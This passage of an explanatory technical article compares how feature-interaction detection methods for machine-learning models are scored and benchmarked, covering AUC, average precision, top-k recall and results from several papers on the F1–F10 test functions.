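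The 2 per cent cutoff could favour Gao and Sun's method, which by design does not report interactions weaker than that. The new answer key therefore leaves out the pairs that the method cannot find. To address this, Gao and Sun repeat the comparison with a 1 per cent cutoff. Their method then finds 76 to 81 per cent of the pairs, and DIAMOND finds 38 per cent. Their method finds about twice as many pairs as DIAMOND with either cutoff and with none, so its lead does not depend on the choice of cutoff.

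The near-perfect scores depend on the method's threshold for reporting an interaction. By default it matches the answer key's threshold of 2 per cent, which mostly explains the score of 100 per cent. If the method's threshold rises to 5 per cent while the answer key's stays at 2, the method finds only 64 per cent of the stronger pairs with trees and 70 per cent with networks. With a threshold of 1 per cent, it finds all of them.

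Excluding the weak pairs also affects the comparison with methods that report long lists. A test based on the H-statistic finds 96 per cent of all true pairs, well ahead of Gao and Sun's method. Without the weak pairs, that lead shrinks to 9 percentage points with trees and disappears with networks. Most pairs on the longer lists are false, which is a good reason, separate from power, to prefer the shorter lists.

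Gao and Sun chose 2 per cent in pilot runs, as the smallest floor that kept their lists nearly empty on functions without interactions and exactly right on the sparse design. They did not use F1–F10 to choose it, which answers the suspicion that they tuned it to the benchmark. But the floor therefore reflects how much spurious interaction two kinds of model pick up from a certain amount of data, and is little guide to how large an interaction must be to matter. In an application the user can decide that. Gao and Sun suggest that an insurer might ignore interactions that move the claim rate by less than 1 per cent. F6 has no such user, so there is no comparable basis for ignoring the three pairs from its cosine term, which all fall just below the floor at about 1.9 per cent.

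Weak pairs can still be detectable. In F6, the test based on the H-statistic finds all eight true pairs, including the six below 2 per cent, while reporting about 49 of the 435 candidates. A random selection of that size would include only about one in nine of the weak pairs, so the trained trees had evidently learned something about these interactions. It would therefore be wrong to relabel such pairs as false. Gao and Sun leave them out when calculating power but do not count them as false discoveries if they are reported, which seems fairer. It would be fairer still to publish the strength of every pair next to its label, for each input range, so that readers could choose their own cutoff. The calculation needs only the formula and a grid.

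## How is the recovery of interactions scored?

Most of the methods in these tests give every pair of features an interaction score. Researchers who know which pairs truly interact can sort all the pairs by score and check how high the true ones rank. Other methods return only a list of the pairs they identify as interacting.

F4 with 30 features can illustrate both. It has 435 candidate pairs, ten true and 425 false. Suppose a method scores 20 false pairs above every true pair, so the true pairs rank 21st to 30th.

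### Comparing every true pair with every false one

With m true pairs and q false ones there are m × q possible comparisons, and the ranking AUC is

AUC = (comparisons in which the true pair scores higher + half of the ties) / (m × q).

*Link Prediction in Complex Networks* (2010), a survey of methods that predict missing links in networks, gives the same formula for a random sample of comparisons. In the example there are 4,250 comparisons. Each of the ten true pairs loses to 20 false ones, which makes 200 losses, so

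AUC = 4,050 / 4,250 = 0.953.

Anyone reading the ranking from the top would go through 20 false pairs before reaching a true one, even though 0.953 looks close to perfect compared with the score of about 0.5 that random scores would give.

Gao and Sun made 353,744 comparisons between a true pair and a false pair from the same run. The H-statistic ranked the true pair higher in about 92 per cent of them. Over a larger set of runs, however, it placed only 48 per cent of the true pairs in the top 15.

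The gap can be much wider in a large search. On the quadratic function with 1,000 features and 950 true pairs, Tsang and colleagues report an AUC of 0.984. This means that, on average, 1.6 per cent of the 498,550 false pairs, or about 8,000, rank above a true pair. The AUC doesn't show how much this number varies between true pairs. It would also be 0.984 if 935 true pairs ranked above every false pair and the other 15 ranked below them all.

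Ties affect the AUC of methods that set most scores to exactly zero. If five of the ten true pairs in the example get positive scores and the other 430 pairs get zero, every pair with a positive score is a true one. But the AUC is only 0.75, because the other five true pairs tie with all the false ones.

### Giving more weight to the top

The precision at some place in a ranking is the share of true pairs among all pairs down to that place. Average precision is the mean of the precisions at the places where the true pairs stand. If the highest true pair is at place r1, the next at r2, and so on,

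AP = (1/r1 + 2/r2 + … + m/rm) / m.

The measure comes from information retrieval. As an online textbook page from the research group Stanford NLP explains, researchers there compute it for each search query and then average over the queries. In the example,

AP = (1/21 + 2/22 + … + 10/30) / 10 = 0.21.

A perfect ranking has an average precision of 1, and a random ranking has an average precision roughly equal to the fraction of candidate pairs that truly interact, which is 0.02 here. By this measure, the ranking is about nine times better than chance but still poor.

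Some researchers score only the first k places. If t of the first k pairs are true, then

precision in the top k = t / k, and recall in the top k = t / m.

Gao and Sun use recall in the top 15 for every function. F9 has 15 true pairs, so a method gets full marks only if it ranks all of them above every other pair. Friedman's benchmark has one true pair, so a method gets full marks even if it ranks that pair fifteenth. *Learning nonlinear interactions and cross-feature couplings with product-unit residual networks* (2026), which tests networks built to multiply their inputs, avoids this problem by setting the cutoff k to the number of true pairs. Precision and recall are then equal, and both would be zero for a method that ranked Friedman's pair fifteenth. Such scores can reach their maximum easily. On a task with two true pairs, all four networks in that paper recovered both pairs in every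 repetition, although their prediction errors differed.

Tsang and colleagues defined top-rank recall to score the recovery of interactions of any order. It is the number of true interactions ranked above the first false one, divided by the total number of true interactions. They ignore any subset of a true interaction. Suppose a ranking for F5 begins {1, 2, 3}, {8, 9}, {8, 9, 10}, {4, 5}, {4, 6}. They ignore {8, 9} because it is a subset of {8, 9, 10}, and {4, 6} is false, so the method has found three of F5's four interactions and scores 0.75.

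Three rankings of the 435 pairs show how far these measures can diverge:

| | 20 false pairs, then all ten true pairs | Nine true pairs, 200 false pairs, then the tenth true pair | One false pair, then all ten true pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking AUC | 0.953 | 0.953 | 0.998 |
| Mean place of the true pairs | 25.5 | 25.5 | 6.5 |
| Average precision | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Precision in the top 10 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
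| Recall in the top 15 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Top-rank recall | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Pairs to read to find all ten | 30 | 210 | 11 |

The paper on product-unit networks also reports the mean place of the true pairs. This gives no information beyond the AUC, because without ties it equals (m + 1)/2 + q(1 − AUC), where m is the number of true pairs and q the number of false ones. Top-rank recall is the strictest measure, since one false pair in first place reduces it to zero however good the rest of the ranking is.

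*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves a result that explains most of the table. When a true item swaps places with a false one directly above it, AUC rises by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but the area under the precision-recall curve, which average precision estimates, rises more for swaps nearer the top. With ten true pairs among 435, each swap adds 1/4,250 to the AUC. Moving the highest true pair from second place to first adds 0.05 to the average precision, but moving the last true pair from place 210 to 209 adds only 0.00002.

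### Why irrelevant features make AUC look better

Suppose the 20 false pairs at the top of the example all come from F4's original ten features. Without the 20 irrelevant features, there are 45 pairs, 35 of them false, and each true pair outranks only 15 of the false ones. The AUC is 15/35 = 0.43, which is worse than guessing. The irrelevant features add 390 false pairs. If the method ranks all of these below the true pairs, the AUC rises to 405/425 = 0.953, although the first 30 places are unchanged and the average precision stays at 0.21.

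Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) argue in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* that rare positive cases, such as the true pairs here, are not a reason to avoid AUC, contrary to common advice in machine learning. They simulated classifiers whose scores came from fixed distributions and varied the ratio of positive to negative cases from 1:1 to 1:99. The typical AUC did not change, while the area under the precision-recall curve changed drastically.

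So the AUC in the example rises because the new false pairs are easy to reject. If they outranked the true pairs as often as the old false pairs do, the AUC would stay at 0.43, and the average precision would fall from 0.21 to about 0.02. How easy they are to reject also depends on the method. The H-statistic measures an interaction as a share of the pair's joint effect, so it can be high for two irrelevant features even when their interaction is close to zero.

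This makes it hard to compare results from designs with 45, 435 and 1,225 pairs under either measure. Richardson and colleagues tried two corrections, subtracting the chance level from the precision-recall area or dividing the area by the chance level, but neither removed the effect of rarity. Separate AUCs for false pairs in which both features matter and for false pairs with an irrelevant feature would be more informative.

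Richardson and colleagues also recommend a partial AUC for people who care about the top of a ranking. It covers only the cutoffs that let in at most a set share of the false cases, such as 10 per cent, and is rescaled so that a random ranking still scores 0.5. The ranking that starts with 20 false pairs scores 0.75, and the ranking that drops one true pair to place 210 scores 0.95. But in the search with 1,000 features, 10 per cent of the false pairs is about 50,000, so the limit should be based on the number of pairs that someone will actually read.

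### Sizes, signs and the cutoff

All of these measures depend only on the order of the pairs. Suppose three true pairs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The ranking is perfect whether the highest-scoring false pair scores 0.01 or 0.69, but a user could tell from the scores where the true pairs end only if it scored 0.01. Methods usually rank pairs by absolute or squared scores, so reporting every negative interaction as an equally strong positive one doesn't affect the measures either. Detecting errors of size requires comparing the values themselves, for example with the squared errors in a later section.

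A ranking also leaves the user to choose a cutoff. Precision in the top ten is a natural measure for F4 only because F4 is known to have ten true pairs, and that number is unknown for a real model. To choose the cutoff, Tsang and colleagues add the top-ranked interactions one at a time to an additive model until it predicts validation data as well as the network that produced the ranking. This method finds interactions that are useful for prediction, so it may leave out a weak one that the network has learned.

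A ranking also puts some pair first even when the function has no interactions. AUC and average precision can't be used to detect this problem, because both formulas divide by zero when there are no true pairs.

### Scoring a list

For a method that sets its own cutoff, the usual measures are

false discovery proportion = false pairs in the list / all pairs in the list,

power = true pairs in the list / m.

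Power is another name for recall, and the false discovery proportion is one minus the precision, or zero by convention if the list is empty. If a method reports the first 30 pairs of the ranking that starts with 20 false pairs followed by all 10 true ones, its power is 1 and its false discovery proportion is 0.67. If it reports only the first 20, its power is 0 and its false discovery proportion is 1. An empty list has a perfect false discovery proportion but zero power, so each number is hard to interpret without the other.

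Some methods aim to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected value of the false discovery proportion over repeated datasets. A low rate does not guarantee that every list is free of false pairs. On the sparse design, Gao and Sun's method with boosted trees returned exactly the three true pairs in 19 of 20 runs, and those three plus one false pair in the other. The false discovery proportion was 0.25 in that run but averaged about 0.01 over all 20.

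If a designer plants no interactions, every reported pair is false, and the average false discovery proportion is the share of runs that return anything. A run that returns one false pair then counts the same as a run that returns 600, so the average length of the lists should also be reported. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026), a benchmark for auditing language models with personas that combine different personal attributes, uses the family-wise error rate for this case, which is the probability of reporting at least one false interaction. This rate equals the false discovery rate when nothing is planted, but it is much stricter when some interactions are real, since a list with 49 true pairs and one false pair counts as a failure. The benchmark switches to precision and recall for datasets with planted interactions.

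### Scoring explanations of single predictions

For explanations of single predictions, Oh computes AUC and precision in the top k separately for each row, with k equal to the number of true pairs. Some rows are hard through no fault of the method. In x1 + x2 + 5x3x4, with inputs uniform between 0 and 1, the expected score of the pair (3, 4) is

5(x3 − 0.5)(x4 − 0.5).

In a row where both features are 0.6, the true pair's score is 0.05, or about 0.04 standard deviations of the function. On the fitted models, the largest score for a false pair averaged between 0.02 and 0.06 standard deviations, depending on the method and model. A false pair can therefore outrank the true pair in such a row even if the method estimates the true pair's score well. When Oh averaged the scores over rows before ranking, all three methods that explain single predictions put the true pairs first in every test. When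 the pairs were ranked within each row, the methods' precision on fitted models was between 0.86 and 0.95.

Because the formula gives the right value for each row, Oh can also use three measures that go beyond order:

- the correlation, over rows, between the reported score and the expected one;
- the sign agreement, which is the share of rows in which those two numbers have the same sign;
- the largest absolute score of any false pair, divided by the standard deviation of the function.

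Correlation, sign agreement and the largest false score detect different errors. A method that reports a tenth of the correct value in every row has perfect correlation and perfect sign agreement. A method that adds 0.5 to every correct value also has perfect correlation, but it gets the sign wrong wherever the correct value lies between −0.5 and 0. Correlation and sign agreement don't involve the false pairs, so the largest false score is needed too. Because that score is a maximum, a single bad pair determines it, and it tends to grow with the number of pairs searched. Functions such as exclusive-or contain no plain product of two inputs, so correlation and sign agreement in this form don't apply to them.

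### What an average can hide

Papers usually summarise F1–F10 with one average. Tsang and colleagues report the same average AUC, 0.92, for their plain network and for the one with subnetworks for main effects. On F6, the plain network scored 0.98 and the network with subnetworks 0.70. Without F6, the plain network averages 0.92 and the network with subnetworks 0.94, so F6 alone hides the second network's average advantage on the other nine functions. Their table has a note about F6, but many readers who look at the average will miss it. They also ran ten trials on each function and dropped the highest and lowest AUC, so their scores would not show whether a method failed badly in one of the ten trials.

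With boosted trees, Gao and Sun's method reached an average power of 0.62, which includes 1.00 on F3, F4 and F10 and 0.13 on F9. The average gives each function the same weight, so the six true pairs of F10 count as much as the fifteen of F9. Pooling all 104 true pairs would lower the power to 0.57. Both averages are valid, but only the results for each function show that the method finds every true pair in some functions and almost none in another.

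### Choosing a score for a use

McDermott and colleagues argue that the choice of measure should depend on how much harm each kind of mistake does, not on how rare positive cases are. If nobody has a particular use in mind, there is no reason to value correcting one ranking mistake over another, and AUC weights all corrections equally. AUC is therefore a reasonable choice for comparing methods in general. Irrelevant features distort it little on the original F1–F10, which have only 45 pairs per function. If false positives are especially harmful, a measure that gives more weight to the top of the ranking is better.

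Feature interactions usually fall into the second group, because people stop reading explanations early. A biologist who can test only ten pairs in the laboratory should look at precision in the top ten. The ranking that puts one true pair at place 210 would give the biologist nine real interactions, and the ranking that starts with 20 false pairs would give none. Average precision is a sensible substitute when users will stop at different places.

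The preference reverses for someone who must find every interaction, for example before replacing a network with a simpler model that has to behave the same way. They would have to read 30 pairs in the ranking that starts with 20 false pairs, but 210 in the ranking that places one true pair far below the others. The position of the last true pair is the most useful measure here, and average precision would score the wrong ranking higher.

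An insurer who wants to add interaction terms to a tariff needs a list of interactions, so the relevant measures are false discovery proportion and power, preferably with power counted only over interactions large enough to affect prices. The family-wise error rate is better suited to an auditor who will publish an accusation based on one reported interaction, because a single false report could do serious harm. A loan applicant who asks why a bank's model refused them needs the interaction's sign to be right and its size roughly right for one prediction, which no ranking measure tests.

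## Which methods rank planted pairs correctly?

In 2018, the best average result on F1–F10 came from a score computed from a neural network's weights. In a 2026 comparison on nearly the same functions, that score did much worse than others computed from a model's predictions or derivatives. The two comparisons differ in much more than the methods they include.

### Methods that fit their own model

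Two-way analysis of variance (ANOVA) is the oldest method. Tsang and colleagues used it to fit a linear model that includes products of features, then test whether the product of two features explains more of the target than chance would. Hierarchical lasso fits all the products at once, with a penalty that sets most of their coefficients to exactly zero and favours products of features that also have main effects. Both methods are designed to find features that multiply each other.

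Additive Groves, which Sorokina and colleagues introduced in 2008, makes no assumption about the form of the interaction. It fits a sum of regression trees twice, once without restrictions and once without letting any tree use both of the features being tested. If the restricted model predicts clearly worse, the two features interact. This follows the general definition closely, but it requires a restricted model for every pair, or 45 models for ten features.

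RuleFit, the rule-based model of Friedman and Popescu, provides one more score, the H-statistic.

### Scores from a network's weights

Neural Interaction Detection, the method of Tsang and colleagues, starts from a trained network. Each unit in the first hidden layer takes a weighted sum of the features and passes it through a nonlinear function. For unit i and a group of features I, the interaction score is

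ω_i(I) = z_i × (the smallest |w_ij| among the features j in I),

where w_ij is the weight from feature j to unit i. The factor z_i limits how much the unit can change the output. To get it, multiply the absolute weights along each path from the unit to the output, and add up the products. The score of a pair is the sum of ω_i over all first-layer units.

Suppose a unit has weights of 0.9, −0.7 and 0.2 for features 1, 2 and 3, and z_i is 2. The unit adds 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 to the score of the pair (1, 2), and 0.4 to the scores of (1, 3) and (2, 3). Using the smaller absolute weight in each pair makes sense because a feature with zero weight cannot interact with others at that unit. But the formula leaves out the unit's constant term and the range of the data, so a unit whose weighted sum never crosses its kink still adds to the score.

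In *Towards Interaction Detection Using Topological Analysis on Neural Networks*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020) use the same weights differently. They divide all the weights by the largest one, then add the connections to an empty network from strongest to weakest. At each first-layer unit, a group of features is "born" when all its members are connected to the unit and the unit has a path to the output. The group "dies" when another feature joins. Its score at that unit is the squared difference between the weights at which it is born and dies. If the weights in the example are already scaled and the path to the output appears early, the group {1, 2} is born at 0.7, dies at 0.2 and scores 0.5² = 0.25. A pair's score is the sum of the scores of all groups that contain both features. Liu and colleagues prove that a small change in the network's weights changes a group's score at most proportionally.

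### The 2018 comparison

Tsang and colleagues compared five methods on F1–F10, with 45 candidate pairs per function. They ran ten trials of the two methods that involve randomness, Additive Groves and their own. Their networks had four hidden layers, with 140, 100, 60 and 20 units. The table shows ranking AUCs, and its last column is for networks with an added subnetwork for each feature's main effect.

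| Function | ANOVA | Lasso | RuleFit | Additive Groves | Neural Interaction Detection, plain | Neural Interaction Detection, subnetworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| F2 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| F3 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F4 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| F5 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
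| F6 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| F7 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| F8 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| F9 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| F10 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Average | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

ANOVA and the lasso are nearly perfect on F1, where all inputs are positive, and good on F8. They do much worse on most of the others, and the formulas show why. F3 contains |x2x3|. On inputs from −1 to 1, the product x2x3 is negative as often as it is positive, and |x2x3| takes the same values either way, so the best coefficient for the product is zero. Similar cancellations affect every interaction in F3 except the one in exp(|x1 − x2|). A method that looks for products can therefore find one of the nine true pairs. If it gives that pair a positive score and all other pairs zero, the pair beats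 all 36 false pairs and the other eight true pairs tie with them:

AUC = (36 + 8 × 18) / (9 × 36) = 0.556.

This is exactly the AUC that Tsang and colleagues report for the lasso on F3. The same reasoning gives the reported AUC to three decimals on F5, F7, F8 and F10. The lasso's low average is therefore weak evidence about how well it finds products, because it mostly reflects how few of the suite's interactions have a product component.

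Additive Groves falls behind on F5 and F6. Over the other eight functions it averages 0.93, the same as Neural Interaction Detection with subnetworks and slightly more than the plain version's 0.91. Tsang and colleagues suspect that the trees in Additive Groves have too little capacity for some of these functions. The product x8x9x10 in F5 may be one difficulty. A tree grows one split at a time, and splitting on any one of these three features leaves the product's average at zero on both sides, so the first split does not improve the fit to the product.

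Tsang and colleagues used the suite to design the winning method as well as to test it. They first tried six ways to combine the weights at a unit, including the largest weight, several kinds of mean and the smallest weight. They kept the smallest because it ranked the most correct interactions ahead of the first false one on F1–F10, and then reported AUCs on the same ten functions. Choosing from only six options probably gave their method a small advantage, but none of the rival methods had it.

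### Retraining the networks

Liu and colleagues repeated the test in 2020 with the same network sizes, applying their persistence score and Neural Interaction Detection to the same trained networks. The persistence score averaged 0.957 and Neural Interaction Detection averaged 0.951. The persistence score was higher on seven functions, tied on two and lower on F10. Its largest lead was 0.03, on F2, where the standard deviation over trials was about 0.05.

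Training made more difference than the choice between the two scores. Neural Interaction Detection's average rose from 0.92 in the 2018 paper to 0.95 here, and its result on F9 rose from 0.83 to 0.97. Both papers use a penalty that pushes weak connections towards zero. When Liu and colleagues made this penalty ten times stronger, the averages fell to 0.885 for the persistence score and 0.876 for Neural Interaction Detection. On F6, both scores dropped from about 1.00 to 0.77 or less because the networks learned part of an interaction as main effects. Changing the size of the network made little difference.

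The drop is a reason to be cautious about interactions taken from one trained model. *Exploring the Cloud of Feature Interaction Scores in a Rashomon Set* argues more generally that models with about the same accuracy can differ in the strength of their interactions, and recommends examining many such models together.

### Methods that query the model

The remaining methods measure how the output responds when the inputs change. Most of them explain one prediction at a time, so ranking pairs for the whole model requires combining scores from many rows.

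Archipelago, the method in *How does this interaction affect me?*, calculates a pair's second difference twice, once with all the other features at their values in the input under study and once with them at their values in a reference input, such as a blank image. It then squares the two results and averages them. A complete check would cover every mixture of input and reference values of the other features, but with 40 features there are about 275 billion mixtures for each pair.

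The Shapley interaction index averages the second difference over all these mixtures. Each possible number of other features at their input values gets equal weight, which is split equally among the sets of that size. For x1x2x3, with an input of all ones and a reference of all zeros, the second difference for features 1 and 2 is 1 if feature 3 has its input value and 0 if it doesn't. The two cases have equal weight, so the index is 1/2.

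TreeSHAP calculates these values exactly for ensembles of decision trees. This is feasible because a tree six splits deep uses at most six features on any path, however many features the data has. SHAP-IQ works with any model but estimates the average from a sample of mixtures.

Integrated Hessians instead uses second derivatives. The second derivative of a function with respect to two features is zero wherever their effects add up. For 5x3x4 it is 5 everywhere. The method sums second derivatives along a straight line from the reference to the input and multiplies the result by the changes in the two features. It doesn't work on networks made of units such as max(w1x1 + w2x2, 0), whose second derivatives are zero everywhere except at the kinks, so researchers replace these units with softplus, a smooth version.

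### Functions made for Archipelago

*How does this interaction affect me?* tests Archipelago on four functions of 40 features, where the input is all ones and the reference is all minus ones. One function is a sum of products and main effects. Each of the other three adds main effects to two logical rules. A rule outputs 1 if every feature on its list has a specified value, and −1 otherwise. Most lists contain 20 features.

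| Method | Products | Both rules require input values | One rule requires reference values | One rule mixes them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANOVA | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Shapley Taylor index | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Neural Interaction Detection | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Integrated Hessians | 1.00 | – | – | – |
| Archipelago | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

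The Shapley Taylor index is a variant of the Shapley interaction index. The table has no results for Integrated Hessians on the rules because the rules have no useful derivatives.

The numbers are AUCs, where 0.5 is chance, so most methods do no better than chance on the rules. Consider two features on a list of 20 that must all equal 1. Their second difference is 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2 when the other 18 features equal 1, and zero otherwise. If every feature is 1 or −1 with equal probability, those 18 all equal 1 in one case out of 262,144. A dataset of ordinary size will probably contain no such row, so ANOVA or a trained network has no example of the interaction to learn from. Archipelago always checks this case because it is one of the two settings it uses for the other features.

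The AUC of 0.50 for the Shapley interaction index is harder to accept, because the exact index ranks the pairs perfectly. The index gives equal weight to every possible number of features set to their input values, so the 18 features all equal 1 with probability 1/19. The exact index is therefore 2/19 for each pair that shares one list, more for pairs that share both, and zero for every false pair. The 0.50 must come from how the experiment estimated the index, presumably with too few samples.

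The paper states that it chose functions that suit Archipelago's two settings. A function that doesn't suit them is just as easy to choose. For example, a rule could require features 1 and 2 to have their input values and features 3 and 4 to have their reference values. Archipelago finds the pairs (1, 2) and (3, 4) but misses the other four, because for those pairs neither setting satisfies the rest of the rule. The paper assumes that larger interactions of this mixed kind do not occur. That assumption is reasonable for text, where the reference is a row of blanks, but less so for a table of house prices, where the reference is another house.

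### The 2026 comparison

Gao and Sun compared more methods on twelve functions: F1–F10, Friedman's benchmark and one other smooth function. They used 10,000 rows and repeated each test with 32 random seeds. Their own score, which they call energy, is the mean square of the residuals in a pair's partial-dependence table. It is essentially the H-statistic without the division by the pair's total variation, which other researchers had already dropped.

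| Score | Model | Recall in the top 15 | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | boosted trees | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| TreeSHAP | boosted trees | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| H-statistic | boosted trees | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Energy | softplus network | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Integrated Hessians | softplus network | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Neural Interaction Detection | softplus network | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| TreeSHAP-IQ | reference software | 0.87 | 0.87 |
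| Archipelago | reference software | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| SHAP-IQ | reference software | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Faith-Shap | reference software | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| H-statistic (hstats) | reference software | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Iterative random forests | reference software | 0.44 | 0.22 |

TreeSHAP-IQ extends TreeSHAP to interactions of any order. Faith-Shap fits interaction scores so that their sums match the model's outputs as closely as possible over all sets of features. Iterative random forests search for features that often appear together on a forest's decision paths.

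Energy has the highest recall on both kinds of model, but its lead of 0.01 is too small a reason to prefer it to TreeSHAP or Integrated Hessians. Its similar recall is more interesting than its lead, because energy needs only predictions and therefore works on any model, whereas TreeSHAP needs the structure of the trees and Integrated Hessians needs derivatives.

The wider gaps within a block are more informative, because the scores in each of the first two blocks come from the same fitted models. On the softplus networks, Integrated Hessians puts 94 per cent of the true pairs in the top 15, and Neural Interaction Detection puts 67 per cent there. The networks had evidently learned the pairs that Neural Interaction Detection missed, but the first-layer weights were a poor guide to them. The H-statistic does badly because it gives lower scores to pairs with strong main effects. A bug is unlikely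 to be the cause, since a separate package, hstats, gives almost the same result.

The choice of model matters too. Energy recovers 88 per cent of the true pairs from the trees and 95 per cent from the networks, a larger gap than that between energy and the closest competing method on either model. The ranking of methods can also depend on the measure. Archipelago beats SHAP-IQ on recall but loses on average precision, because it gets more true pairs into the top 15 but ranks more false pairs above them.

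### Why the two tables do not line up

Neural Interaction Detection scored 0.92 in 2018 and 0.67 in 2026, but the scores aren't directly comparable because the first is an AUC and the second is recall in the top 15. Gao and Sun also used 30 features on F1–F10, which makes 435 candidate pairs instead of 45. With an AUC of 0.92 on F4, about three false pairs outrank the average true pair when there are 45 candidates, and about 34 do when there are 435.

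The models and the data also changed. The 2018 networks had units with kinks and a weight penalty, while the 2026 networks had smooth units. Gao and Sun's code for the suite draws inputs from 0 to 1 instead of −1 to 1, which removes two interactions.

The choice of measure can greatly affect how well the H-statistic appears to perform. In Gao and Sun's runs it ranks near the bottom of the table, even though it gets 92 per cent of direct comparisons right, which looks much better than its average AUC of 0.76 in 2018. Energy gets 99.4 per cent of the same comparisons right, but the gap is much wider in recall, where the H-statistic scores 0.48 and Energy 0.88.

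### Who ran the tests

In all four papers, the authors' own method came first or tied for first. This can happen without cheating, because authors know how to tune their own method and tend to choose tests that show the problem they set out to solve. They may also spend less effort on rival methods. Liu and colleagues reran Neural Interaction Detection, but their results for ANOVA, the lasso, RuleFit and Additive Groves are identical to those in the 2018 paper.

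Methods usually score lower in later tests by other researchers. Archipelago had a perfect AUC on the functions made for it, but a recall of 0.77 and an average precision of 0.63 in Gao and Sun's comparison. Neural Interaction Detection is a partial exception, since it did better in Liu and colleagues' test than in its developers' own test. Its near-chance results on the logical rules come from a paper whose first author, Michael Tsang, also led the work that introduced the method.

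A result that favours a competing method deserves more trust than one that shows a narrow win for the researchers' own. By that standard, the best-supported entries in the 2026 table are the 0.94 for Integrated Hessians on networks and the 0.87 for TreeSHAP on trees, because Gao and Sun had no stake in making either method look good.

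## Why can a method succeed on the formula and fail on a trained model?

Most comparisons in the previous section ran each method only on trained models, so a wrong ranking could come from either the method or the model. Oh's design can often show which, because it runs each test on the formula itself and then on models fitted to data from the formula.

Oh used eight short functions. Four are the single product, the exclusive-or, the three-way product and the conditional function described earlier. The others are an additive function (x1 + 2x2 + x3 − x4), a negative product (2x1 − 5x1x2 + x3), a pair of products (3x1x2 − 3x3x4 + x5) and the single product with correlated inputs. For each function and each of five random seeds, Oh added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the training data and fitted a random forest, boosted trees and a neural network. The methods that explain single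 predictions then scored all 28 pairs of the eight inputs in each of 20 test rows. At the first level, these methods queried the formula instead of the model.

One of these methods is k-SII, a variant of the Shapley interaction index that divides a prediction among single features and groups of features up to a chosen size, which is two here. The table gives precision in the top k, where k is the number of true pairs, averaged over the seven functions that contain interactions.

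| Method | Formula | Forest | Boosted trees | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-SII, each prediction | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Oh's own method, each prediction | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| TreeSHAP-IQ, each prediction | – | 0.91 | 0.91 | – |
| H-statistic, whole model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.15 |

A method can get a perfect score on the formula even if it estimates the strength of interactions badly. When no term couples two features, their second difference is exactly zero in every row, so any truly interacting pair with a nonzero score ranks higher.

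On fitted models, the false pairs no longer score zero. In models trained on the additive function, which has no interactions, the largest k-SII score averaged about 0.04 standard deviations of the output for forests and boosted trees and 0.01 for networks. Even scores this small can rank a false pair above a true pair in rows where the true pair's score is close to zero.

TreeSHAP-IQ gives the clearest evidence of where these errors come from. It calculates its scores for a tree ensemble exactly, without sampling, yet false pairs fill 9 per cent of its top places. By its definition those pairs do interact slightly in the trees, so the errors come from the model. With k-SII, the errors come from both the model and the method. k-SII evaluates all 256 combinations of the eight features but compares them with a sample of only 100 background rows. When Oh drew new background rows for forests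 trained on the two products, the scores of the true pairs varied with a standard deviation of 31 per cent of their mean.

The same irregularities do more harm when a method has to classify how a feature acts, for example as "reversed" or "switched off" by the other features. Oh compared such labels on the fitted models with the labels on the formula. When Oh labelled each background row separately and took the majority label, the labels agreed in 52 per cent of cases for forests, 48 per cent for boosted trees and 42 per cent for networks. Averaging the effects first, and ignoring any below a tenth of the output's standard deviation, raised agreement to 95 per cent for all three. Oh attributes the low agreement to the stepwise shape of fitted models, which makes single comparisons look like interactions. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the networks are not stepwise and they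 agreed least. Much of the improvement also comes from the threshold, since agreement is only 60 to 70 per cent when the threshold is a hundredth of the standard deviation.

The H-statistic's drop in score is of a different kind. It scores 0.15 on networks, little better than the 0.04 to 0.11 expected from a random ranking with one to three true pairs. The networks had learned the interactions, since k-SII and Oh's method, averaged over rows, ranked every true pair above all other pairs on the same networks. The same holds for the boosted trees.

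### A share that stays at 1 as the interaction vanishes

Gao and Sun explain how the H-statistic can do this. Take the partial-dependence surface of a pair and split it into an overall mean, two main effects and a table of residuals. Let M be the sum of the mean squares of the two main effects, and Δ the mean square of the residuals. Then M + Δ is the variance of the surface, and

H² = Δ / (M + Δ) = 1 / (1 + M/Δ).

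Only the ratio M/Δ matters. Shrinking the whole surface to a millionth of its height leaves H² unchanged.

Suppose that four independent features take the values −1 and 1 with equal probability, that the true function is 10x1 + x1x2, and that a model has learned

10x1 + x1x2 + εx3x4,

where ε is a small error. The surface for features 1 and 2 has the values 11, 9, −9 and −11. The surface for features 3 and 4 has only the values ε and −ε, because everything else in the function averages to zero.

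| Pair | M | Δ | H² |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), in the true function | 100 | 1 | 1/101 |
| (3, 4), a fitting error | 0 | ε² | 1 |

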